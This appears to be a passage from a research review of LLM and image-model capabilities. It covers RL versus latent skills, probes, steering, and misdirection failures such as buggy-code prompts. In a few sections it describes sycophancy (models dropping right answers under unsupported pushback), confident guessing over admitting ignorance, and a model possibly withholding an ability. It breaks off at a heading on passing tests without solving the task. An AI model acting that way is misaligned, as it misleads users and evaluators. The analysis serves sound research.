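Another way to find where a solution goes wrong is to do part of it for the model. To plot a handoff curve, Qu gives the model the first t steps of a verified solution and measures how often it completes the rest correctly. The composition gap is H(t) − H(0), where H(t) is that success rate and H(0) is the rate without help. Qu treats a large gap as consistent with difficulty in combining steps. The image experiment in which one model finished a picture that another had started used much the same idea.

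Help leaves a model fewer steps to get wrong, so a gap between its success rates with and without help isn't enough to show that it has trouble combining steps. Suppose a model gets each of four steps right 80% of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem 41% of the time, and 80% of the time if someone supplies three steps. The gap is 39 points even though the model has no special trouble combining them. Better evidence would be a success rate that rises much more steeply as steps are supplied than the single-step rates predict.

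Varying the help a model gets can narrow down the cause of its failure. An experimenter can give the model only the current string, or give it the string and name the next operation. If the model succeeds only when the operation is named, it can carry out the step but has trouble choosing it. Qu proposes these comparisons but doesn't report handoff curves for the string models, so it is unclear how well the comparisons work in practice.

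### Where reinforcement learning taught new combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, had more success with reinforcement learning on a similar task. They taught 25 string functions with meaningless names, such as "func_16", to Llama 3.1 8B. They showed the model each function's definition and collected its correct solutions, then fine-tuned it on those solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each function did.

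They then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in a row, rewarding only the correct final answer. Success rose from about 5% to 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. The test problems used functions that the model had learned earlier but never practised during reinforcement learning, so it must have learned something general about chaining functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on those functions to about 90% but left success on three-function problems near zero.

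The main difference from Qu's experiment is that the starting model could already solve many two-function problems if it had enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem and dropped any problem where all the answers were right or all were wrong, so every remaining problem had at least one correct answer to reinforce. Qu cites this work as an example of the composition-limited regime. That description fits the longer chains, but training on the two-function problems was closer to amplification. The model gained new coverage by practising short combinations it could already sometimes solve and then applying the same skill to longer ones.

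Model size and prior training may matter too. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on plenty of code has had many examples of nested function calls, whereas Qu's models were much smaller and had just been fine-tuned on one operation at a time.

The errors also changed. Before this training, the model left out one of the functions in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. Afterwards it never did, and its most common error was a mistake inside a single function. The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown but practised chaining only on strings improved from 17% to 35% on problems with three numbers, while a model without those basics failed completely.

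Other experiments mostly support the idea that a model needs some earlier practice at combining the parts. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with scrambled number names, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. Success improved substantially if the fine-tuning data had included chains of two, but not at all if it had included only single problems. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), supervised practice on chains of four string functions brought a model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50%. Without that practice, reinforcement learning stayed below 3% even with twice as much training.

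*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports an apparent counterexample. A model trained with final-answer rewards learned to solve problems that it had rarely solved before, even when allowed far more samples. But the model had already practised chaining, because its pre-training consisted of chains of simple symbol replacements, and it may have had a few early successes to learn from.

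The same pattern appears in ordinary mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on two skills separately improved each one but seldom helped with problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became part of the other. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems.

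How hard a combination is depends on how its steps are arranged as well as how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked which Countdown expressions a model learned during training. It mastered balanced ones such as (9 − 4) × (6 + 2) before deeply nested ones, and it remained weak at those with most of the operations on the right, such as 9 − (4 × (6 + 2)). Both examples use three operations, so they would seem equally difficult if we only counted operations.

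### Planning and execution

To solve a math problem, a model has to choose the steps itself (planning) and then carry them out correctly (execution). *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (Qin, Park et al., 2025) measures these separately on MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key steps of each reference solution and checked whether any were missing from the model's answer. If the answer included them all, GPT-4.1-mini then looked for mistakes in carrying them out.

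Even a model with half a billion parameters found a valid plan for most problems. Execution was much weaker, and both larger model size and GRPO improved it more than they improved planning. GRPO reduced elementary mistakes in mathematics and logic, but not errors about facts taught in high school. With 64 samples per problem at each model's best temperature, training didn't significantly raise coverage, and Qin and colleagues found no test problems that only the trained model could solve. They call this limit a "coverage wall".

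The paper blames weak planning for the problems the model couldn't solve, but its results don't fully establish this. Planning succeeded on most problems overall, though the model could have failed at either stage on the unsolved ones. Grading the plans for those problems alone would test the explanation more directly.

This result and the string experiment by Yuan and colleagues seem to conflict because the models had different weaknesses before training. The string model knew the functions but usually failed to chain them, and reinforcement learning fixed the chaining while leaving mistakes inside the functions. The mathematics models usually had a plan but made mistakes in following it. In both cases, training mostly improved whichever part was failing often but not always.

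Reinforcement learning can improve planning when the model already tries good plans some of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught one model two ways to solve arithmetic problems: working forwards from the starting number or backwards from the result. At first the model picked between them at random, but reinforcement learning quickly taught it which method suited which problem, and its success on longer problems rose from 47% to 96%. A model that knew only the forward method barely improved, from 57% to 58%.

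Qin and colleagues also built a toy version of mathematical problem solving to see when a model can get past the wall. Coverage rose more when they removed misleading cues from the problems, reduced the number of possible actions or used four times as much reinforcement learning data. The wall therefore depends partly on the training data, at least in a simple setting.

### Mid-training as preparation

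Developers can supply missing parts, or practice at combining them, in mid-training. This stage comes between general pre-training and post-training, and the model still learns to predict text, but from more carefully chosen data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) studies the effect of mid-training in 100-million-parameter models trained from scratch on synthetic word problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was correct.

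On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt success but not coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 samples. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, raised coverage on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. Training only on much harder problems worked less well. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves when given many attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves.

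They also tested how much pre-training exposure to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, a model needs before reinforcement learning can help there. When two-operation problems in the new setting made up 0.1% of pre-training or less, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to that setting. With 1%, or about 100 million of the 10 billion pre-training tokens, the skills transferred to problems with 20 operations. The models had also trained on long chains of operations in the familiar setting, so this doesn't show that having the primitives is enough by itself.

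To test mid-training, Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of compute between supervised training (the mid-training) and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using most of the compute for mid-training gave the best first-attempt results on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while using most of it for reinforcement learning worked better on problems with 15 to 20.

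## Can a model hold an ability that its outputs do not show?

In Qu's string experiment, some models failed whenever a prompt asked for an addition alone, yet performed the same addition inside longer solutions. A test of outputs can therefore miss an ability the model has. Researchers can look for such abilities by drawing more samples, improving the prompts, reading the model's internal states, changing those states during generation, or training the model lightly. All of these methods have revealed abilities that ordinary prompts did not reveal, but they can also make a model look more capable than it is.

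### Probes, steering and light fine-tuning

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether an answer is correct. If the probe works on new examples, the hidden states contain the information, but the model may never use it. A probe can also learn the task from its training examples instead of reading the result from the model, so researchers usually keep probes simple.

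Steering changes the hidden states while the model is generating, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, at one layer. If the model then produces the desired output, its later layers are able to produce it, which a probe can't show. But the vector may contain part of the solution, especially if the researcher fitted it to examples of that output.

Light fine-tuning updates a model's weights using a small number of examples. The 2021 definition accepts it as one way to prove that a model has an ability, provided that the fine-tuning adds nothing new. A large gain shows that the model needed little training to perform the skill, but not that it had the skill beforehand.

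None of these methods can prove that a model lacks an ability. The probe may be too simple, the vector may point the wrong way, or the examples may be badly chosen. The model may also withhold the ability, so failing to elicit it is only weak evidence that it is absent.

### Facts that a model recognises but doesn't produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe in *Inside-Out* to look for facts that language models encode but don't output. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and had a language model mark each one right or wrong.

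Gekhman and colleagues then measured how often different scoring methods ranked a right answer above a wrong one. One method used the probability that the model would generate the answer. Another used the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The third was a linear probe applied to the model's hidden state for the question and answer together. They trained the probe on separate questions, so it couldn't memorise the test answers.

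One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The generation probability ranked three pairs correctly, the "True" question five, and the probe all eight. Yet "Volvo Buses" never appeared among the 1,000 samples.

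On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best method without access to hidden states. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer to the candidates by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those the model never got right. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the true answer also had a generation probability below 1%.

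This is good evidence that repeated sampling can miss something the model encodes, but weaker evidence that the model could have answered. The probe only had to recognise the right name among the candidates, which is easier than recalling it. When every sampled answer was wrong, the right name was also the only candidate that came from a database rather than from the model. The probe might have responded partly to that difference, and adding false names from the same database would help test this.

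Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples improved accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% when the models took the most likely token at each step to 23.7%. Adding the true answer to the list raised accuracy to 32.0%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3% without any added answers, so the probe often failed to pick a right answer that the model had generated. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses.

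*Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering lets a model recall some facts that are otherwise practically unreachable, even for simple questions that need no chain of logic. Two mechanisms seem to contribute. The extra tokens give the model more room to compute, regardless of their meaning, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. However, a false fact in the reasoning makes a false final answer more likely.

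Recall also seems to be the main limit in stronger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared 13 language models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that the strongest encode more than 95% of those facts. Failures were most common on rare facts and reversed questions, such as asking which book a person wrote instead of who wrote the book.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses an easier test that needs no access to hidden states. The test supplies the first token of the right answer and leaves the model to complete it. This cue might help only by narrowing the options, so the control supplies wrong first tokens that are equally likely and begin answers of the same type. If the right token helps more than expected from the control, the model probably had the fact but failed to retrieve it.

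*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning makes recall more reliable without adding new facts, as long as the model already gives the correct answer occasionally. If a fact never appears in 1,000 samples, training will rarely find a correct answer to reinforce, so it is better to try reasoning or a cue first.

### Steering a base model towards reasoning

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) used steering to test whether models already have reasoning skills before post-training. It compared nine base models with "thinking" versions, which developers had trained to work through a problem before answering. Four of the thinking models had learned through reinforcement learning, four through distillation (imitating a stronger model's solutions), and one through both.

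For each pair, a small network sorted the sentences in the thinking model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. The researchers trained one steering vector for each kind to push the base model towards the token that the thinking model would choose. During the test, both models predicted every next token, and the prediction was kept if they agreed. When they disagreed, a classifier used the thinking model's hidden state to select one of the kinds, and the matching vector was added to the base model, which then generated the token itself.

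On average, steering recovered about 76% of the accuracy gained through reinforcement learning and 11% of the gain from distillation. The 11% appears to include the mixed model, since the four purely distilled models average 8.5% in the published results. The clearest comparison uses the same 32-billion-parameter base model for both kinds of training.

| How the thinking model learned | Test | Base model | Steered base model | Thinking model | Share of gain recovered |
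|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Distillation | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

The two thinking models were about equally accurate, so a difference in the size of the gain can't explain the result. In the pairs trained with reinforcement learning, Venhoff and colleagues steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In controls on two of these pairs, choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the models worse than the unsteered base.

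These controls show that the content of the vectors matters, but not that all of it came from the base model. Venhoff and colleagues fitted the vectors to the thinking model's tokens and also used that model to choose where to steer. The base model could evidently carry out many useful steps when the steering indicated which kind to take, much as it could when Zhang and colleagues used a few of the trained model's tokens, but it couldn't organise those steps alone.

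Their conclusion that reinforcement learning mainly teaches when to use existing skills fits the easier problems best. For the two larger models trained this way, steering recovered only 49% to 60% of the gain on the two harder tests. The rest might be new skill, or something that a dozen vectors can't express. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures for distillation are similarly ambiguous, since distillation may install new ways of reasoning or their method may be bad at finding the right vectors.

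### Early evidence from image models

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) reported hidden abilities in small image models before most of the current work on post-training. The researchers trained a generator on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue ones. They repeated the training five times and tested each model as it learned. In some runs, the ordinary prompt worked after about 8,000 training steps, while in others it never did.

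Two other approaches worked consistently from about 6,000 training steps. One added or subtracted the components for "blue" and "small" inside the model. The other specified a stronger blue in the input than any in the training set. Park and colleagues also put the prompt-processing part of a finished model into earlier versions of the same model. Versions from about the time the interventions began to work could then draw small blue circles. The image network had apparently learned to combine colour and size before the model learned to connect the prompt with that ability.

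A similar gap appeared with photographs of faces. A model trained without pictures of women with hats still couldn't draw them on request after 2 million steps, but researchers could get it to draw them after about 500,000 steps by changing its internals. These were small models on narrow tasks, so the timings can't be applied to current generators. The experiment still shows that a model can have an ability for thousands of steps before prompting brings it out.

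Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, studied the intermediate layers of the text encoder, the network that converts a prompt into numbers for the image network. They took the output of every fourth encoder layer in two image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, applied the encoder's usual final scaling, and generated a picture from each output.

For simple prompts about a coloured object or a relation such as "a cat in a box", about 80% of the failures had a correct picture at an earlier layer, so later layers lost the information. Failures on prompts that required knowledge of a rare animal or a famous face seldom had an earlier success, so the encoder probably lacked the information. When asked for "a black bird and a green bear", the model drew a black bear at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase.

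The 80% figure may overstate how much the later layers lost, because the method gives the model extra attempts. If each of six earlier layers had an independent 25% chance of producing a correct picture, at least one would succeed 82% of the time. Generating the same number of pictures from the final layer, each with a new seed, would be a fairer baseline.

### Where current image models go wrong

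Work from 2026 tries to locate composition failures more precisely. A prompt can fail because the text encoder loses which colour belongs to which object, because the image network doesn't use that information, or because the model plans the wrong layout. The evidence for each explanation comes from different models, and some of it conflicts.

In *The Plan, Not the Decoder*, Gonuguntla (2026) studied GoT-R1-1B, an image model that writes a plan before it draws. The plan names the objects and gives coordinates for a box around each one, so a program can check the plan before the model draws the picture. On 300 prompts about spatial relations, 94% of the pictures followed the relation in the plan. But about one plan in five contradicted the prompt, and many others put the boxes too close together.

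Editing the plans shows that this was the main cause of failure. Gonuguntla moved the boxes to match the prompt, keeping their sizes and the rest of the text, and the share of correct pictures rose from 75.0% to 85.7%. Replacing the plans with simple, correct ones raised the share to 88.3%. The model could therefore draw many layouts that it had failed to plan. However, a program supplied the correct relation, so these results don't show whether the model understood the prompt.

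The planner got 98% of layouts correct when the prompt said "left" but only about 54% when the prompt described the same layouts with "right". Gonuguntla attributes this to a tendency to put the first object named at the top left. Because the planner could usually produce the same layouts when the prompt said "left", the failure seems to come more from this tendency than from a missing skill. At 7 billion parameters, the planner made fewer mistakes, and repairing its boxes brought only a small gain that could be due to chance.

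To explain why explicit plans might be necessary, Gonuguntla also reports that text encoders store almost no information about binding, or which property belongs to which object. In the encoders used by SDXL, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the pooled embedding, a single list of numbers for the whole prompt, barely differed between prompts with swapped properties. A linear probe never recovered which object stood in which relation to the other. These measurements come from earlier, unaudited work that Gonuguntla uses only as background. They also don't cover the separate list of numbers that the encoder produces for each token, which may store binding information.

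In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested those token lists by replacing each word's list with an average taken from unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. This removed the information the encoder had added about the rest of the prompt, leaving only the words and their order. Stable Diffusion 3 and two FLUX models still produced pictures about as good and as faithful to the prompt as before, even for prompts about colours, counts and positions. The image network can evidently distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box" without that information.

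A probe can find information that a model barely uses. For example, it might find rich information about sentence structure in the encoder's output, even though removing that information hardly changes the picture. This doesn't show that the models compose scenes well, since the pictures made with and without the information could match the prompt equally badly.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that the text encoder limits what the rest of an image generator can do. In its tests, GenEval scores rose with encoder size. But the models were only partly trained, so a larger encoder might have helped them learn faster without raising their final limit. It might also represent individual words better, which would fit Spingarn and colleagues' result.

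*ORCA* (Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues, 2026) argues that the information is present but that ordinary training never connects it to what things look like. The paper adds a second training goal that pushes the image network's hidden states towards features from a separate vision model, using the difference between two text encoders to determine which features to match. After 150,000 steps, this raised a small generator's GenEval score from 0.191 to 0.272.

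A better score after different training doesn't show why the original training failed. An older method that also copies features from a vision model, but doesn't use the prompt to choose them, reached 0.249. About 70% of the gain therefore didn't depend on the text signal that Hemmat and colleagues consider essential. Their main test of that signal measured image quality, not binding. Even after the new training, only 7% of pictures for prompts about position were correct. Hemmat and colleagues trained small models from scratch and didn't test Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, where Spingarn and colleagues found that the image network hardly needs the encoder's information about sentence structure.

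A developer who finds where a failure is visible may still not know where to repair it. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, compared prompts for common combinations, such as a red pizza, with prompts for rare ones, such as a blue pizza. They predicted the encoding of each full prompt from the encodings of its parts. The prediction error perfectly separated rare combinations from common ones in all three text encoders they tested, before any image was generated.

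They then trained small adapters to reduce that error. The encodings improved on this measure, but the pictures didn't. On six prompts, the share of the object in the requested colour fell by 6.8 percentage points. Strengthening the link to the text inside the image network raised that share by 2.7 points on the same prompts. The evidence is thin. It covers only colours, and a larger test of edits at individual places in the image network found gains of less than 1 point, which could be due to chance. Wu and Summa also cite earlier work that did improve pictures by adjusting the text encoding, using a goal tied to image generation. So their result counts against only one way of repairing the encoding.

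These disagreements matter for the cup and the umbrella. Image generators usually keep the text encoder frozen during training. If Flow-GRPO did so too, its training couldn't have restored the word "left" if the encoder had lost it. Yet training fixed nearly all the position errors, so in that case the encoder's output already contained enough information to place the cup. This suggests that the errors came from how the image network responded to the word, at least for short prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

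### When does training reveal an ability, and when does it teach one?

No agreed number of examples separates revealing an ability from teaching it, and the content of the examples matters more than their number. A single sentence can teach a model that Volvo Buses makes the B58. The eight false sums that Misra and colleagues used helped prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but they could hardly have taught it arithmetic.

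Very small changes can still be informative when the skill is broad. Venhoff and colleagues cite work showing that training on one well-chosen example markedly improved reasoning. They also cite an experiment in which rank-1 adapters, which restrict the change in each weight matrix to a single simple pattern, recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. One example can't contain a general method for mathematics, so most of the skill was probably already in the model.

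The result of fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is harder to interpret. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained small generators from scratch on 54,000 pictures of one coloured shape behind another, and varied how many showed a particular feature, such as a square in front. Success fell gradually as that number shrank, then dropped sharply once fewer than about 1% of the pictures (540) showed the feature. A model that already draws squares elsewhere can therefore learn to put them in front from a few hundred pictures. If fine-tuning on a similar number produces a skill, the training may well have taught it.

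Steering vectors raise the same question, because researchers can fit them to data. In Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' experiment, when the training set contained no squares in front, prompts failed completely, but steering succeeded more than half the time. However, they had fitted the vector to pictures of that combination, so some of the information may have come from those pictures rather than from the model. Park and colleagues' interventions are clearer evidence of an existing ability, because they only recombined or exaggerated properties that the model had already learned separately.

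When the training captions left out features of the picture, steering with fitted vectors worked better than prompting, but its success still fell quickly as the captions became less complete. This is relevant to positions, which ordinary captions rarely mention. A model may have seen thousands of cups beside umbrellas without learning to control how they are arranged.

A researcher should look at how performance changes with the amount of training. A jump after a few examples followed by a plateau suggests that training revealed a skill or taught a format. Raghavendra and colleagues saw this pattern with formatting errors but not with reasoning errors. A steady climb suggests that the examples are teaching a new skill, or at least making a weak one more reliable.

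The test cases should also require the skill without repeating the training answers. This applies to reinforcement learning too, because rewarding a lucky guess can teach the model a fact. The most useful control is to give the same training to a model that almost certainly lacks the skill, such as a much earlier checkpoint from pre-training. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill to both.

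## Which failures occur although the ability is present?

Researchers usually look for hidden abilities by helping a model do more than it normally does. They can also take a task the model does well and find a change to the prompt that makes it fail. The weights are the same in both cases, so the failure can't be due to the model never having learned the skill. If the change didn't also make the task harder, it must have steered the model towards a worse output.

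### Buggy code in the prompt

In their 2021 study of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the model wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it contained good code. An instruction to write correct code helped a little but didn't close the gap.

The results with good code show that Codex could do better, which meets one of the two requirements in the 2021 definition of misalignment. The other is that the model can tell when the user wants correct code. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, but assumed that light fine-tuning could teach Codex to detect the instruction, which is plausible for such a simple sentence.

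*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that larger models wrote more correct code even after a buggy prompt, but that the gap between good and buggy prompts widened. The likely reason is that buggy code in the training data tends to be followed by more buggy code, so the better a model predicts text, the more faithfully it should continue bugs with bugs. If so, the problem comes from the pre-training objective.

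Chen and colleagues also consider the explanation that buggy prompts might be so unlike the training data that Codex can't write good code after them. But public code is full of small mistakes, so such prompts probably resemble the training data. A useful control would be a prompt that is just as unusual but correct, such as working code with strange variable names.

A later experiment shows why the prompt change mustn't make the task harder. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four open code models on partly written programs, some containing a potential bug. The table shows the range of first-attempt success rates across the models on two problem sets.

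| What the model received | Buggy-HumanEval | Buggy-FixEval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct partial program | 41.1–54.9% | 24.1–37.8% |
| Partial program with a potential bug | 0.5–3.1% | 1.2–4.3% |
| No partial program | 3.9–9.3% | 2.9–8.6% |

The drop from the first row to the second is too large to be explained by misdirection alone. A correct start completes part of the task for the model, while a buggy one requires the model to notice the bug and work around it. The paper suggests that the models may be unable to do this because high-quality code rarely contains such workarounds. That inability would be a capability deficit.

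The comparison with no partial program is better evidence that the context misled the models, although the gap is only a few percentage points. The models did better with no code than with buggy code, so they would have scored higher by ignoring the buggy code and writing the function from scratch. These models had at most 6 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, so the effect sizes are probably out of date.

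### Giving up a right answer

Researchers can test sycophancy in much the same way. The model answers a question, the user objects without giving a reason, and the researcher checks whether the answer changes. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

This flip rate doesn't show how often models abandoned a correct answer. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right. When challenged, one drops 20 right answers and corrects 5 wrong ones, while the other drops 5 right answers and corrects 20 wrong ones. Both have a flip rate of 25%, but the first model's score falls to 55 and the second's rises to 85.

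*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) studied eleven frontier models and found that their sycophancy ranking when the user merely challenged an answer was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user stated an opposing opinion. There may therefore be no single most sycophantic model.

A model may also change its answer because it was unsure. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students asking for help. When the student suggested nothing, one model gave the right answer, B, a probability of 63.7%. When the student mentioned particular options, it answered B, C or D, depending on which ones. The model had already given more than a third of the probability to other answers, so a suggestion could reasonably change its choice.

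*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that pressure had several times more effect on questions where a model was close to undecided. But in the most affected models, about half of the total effect came from questions they had answered with certainty, where doubt is a much harder explanation to support.

Researchers can exclude many lucky guesses before measuring sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly both before and after the options changed places. Random guessing among four options would pass both checks only about 6% of the time. The sycophancy rate is the share of the remaining questions on which at least one wrong opinion changes the answer.

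The "at least one" rule makes the rate depend on how many opinions the researcher tries. If each of three wrong opinions had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, the model would count as sycophantic on 27% of questions. Pass@k rises with k for the same reason.

Changing an answer is sometimes the right response, of course. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore proposes two separate measures:

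- Unsupported yielding is how often the model abandons a right answer when the user pushes back without new information.
- Rational updating is how often it corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence.

A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on avoiding unsupported yielding and as badly as possible on rational updating. Developers who train against sycophancy and measure only yielding could therefore produce a stubborn model without noticing.

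There is good evidence that preference training contributes to sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites Sharma and colleagues, who traced answer flips to a training signal that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. The smaller Olmo 3 model provides more direct evidence, since its sycophantic agreement rose after the DPO stage. But preference data can't be the only cause, because the model sometimes sided with users before DPO.

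Studies of hidden states also suggest that the model still has the right answer when it gives in. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites an experiment in which Wang and colleagues used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. They found that the late layers overrode an answer the model had already represented correctly.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

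A model asked for a date it never learned may make one up. The missing date is a capability deficit, but the model could still have said that it didn't know. More factual training might supply the date, while a different reward might stop the model from guessing.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that measures knowledge and guessing separately. It contains 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Two of the scores are:

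hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so it shows roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind the benchmark, reported large differences between leading models. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, so a high rate of guessing doesn't mean a model knows little.

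To see how much guessing matters, suppose two models know the answers to the same 100 of 200 questions. On the remaining 100, the first guesses wrongly 4% of the time and the second 59%.

| Result | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 59 |
| Questions declined | 96 | 41 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy when it answers | 96% | 63% |
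| Net score | 48 | 20.5 |

Ordinary accuracy can't distinguish these models, but a user who relies on their answers would quickly notice the difference.

Models with similar net scores can also differ in how often they answer correctly and how often they hallucinate. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%, while Astra answered 63% correctly and had a rate of 51%. If a wrong answer subtracted two points instead of one, their scores would be about 35 and 25. The better choice therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

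Argon's rate was 15% in September and 4% in October because the two figures come from different versions of the test. The revised version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, removed questions that had become too easy. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%, and it is unclear why Argon's fell so much more. Small differences between models on this measure probably aren't meaningful.

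### Knowing what one doesn't know

A high hallucination rate might reflect a missing ability, because a model can abstain sensibly only if it can judge what it knows. The prompt includes an instruction to abstain when unsure, so a model that guesses anyway may be unable to tell when it is unsure.

When a model becomes more cautious, the answers it stops giving help show whether it can judge its own knowledge. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets half of them right. If it then declines 40 of them at random, it loses about 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If it can judge its own knowledge well, nearly all the answers it drops will be wrong.

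Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. Random abstention would normally have lowered accuracy too. But Astra is a different model and may know more facts, which could hide the loss of some right answers.

A cleaner test would ask one model the same questions twice, once with permission to abstain and once without. Any extra right answers in the second run would be either lucky guesses or facts the model could have given in the first. Such a test would help explain why Argon's accuracy on the revised test was 10 points below Carbon's, since part of that gap may come from Argon abstaining on questions it could have answered. Gekhman and colleagues' probes also suggest that a model's hidden states can contain better information about which answers are right than its outputs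 do.

Changing the reward changes how often models guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. This suggests that the smaller models were worse at judging when to abstain, so guessing probably comes from both misdirected preference and missing ability.

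### Why training rewards guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that guessing persists because most tests reward it. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. A model optimised for such tests should therefore always guess.

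If a wrong answer instead loses m points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − m(1 − p) on average. This beats abstaining only when p is greater than m/(1 + m). AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3, the model would have to be more than 75% sure.

Training with a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives a model no credit for answering "I don't know". Preference training can make this problem worse, because annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn to favor the same answers, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

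Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored rather than add more tests for hallucination. This makes sense because a separate test has little influence if the scores that developers compete on still reward guesses. But penalizing wrong answers can also reward a model for saying too little. When Jackson and colleagues introduced AA-Omniscience, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 they tested.

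### Passing the tests without solving the task

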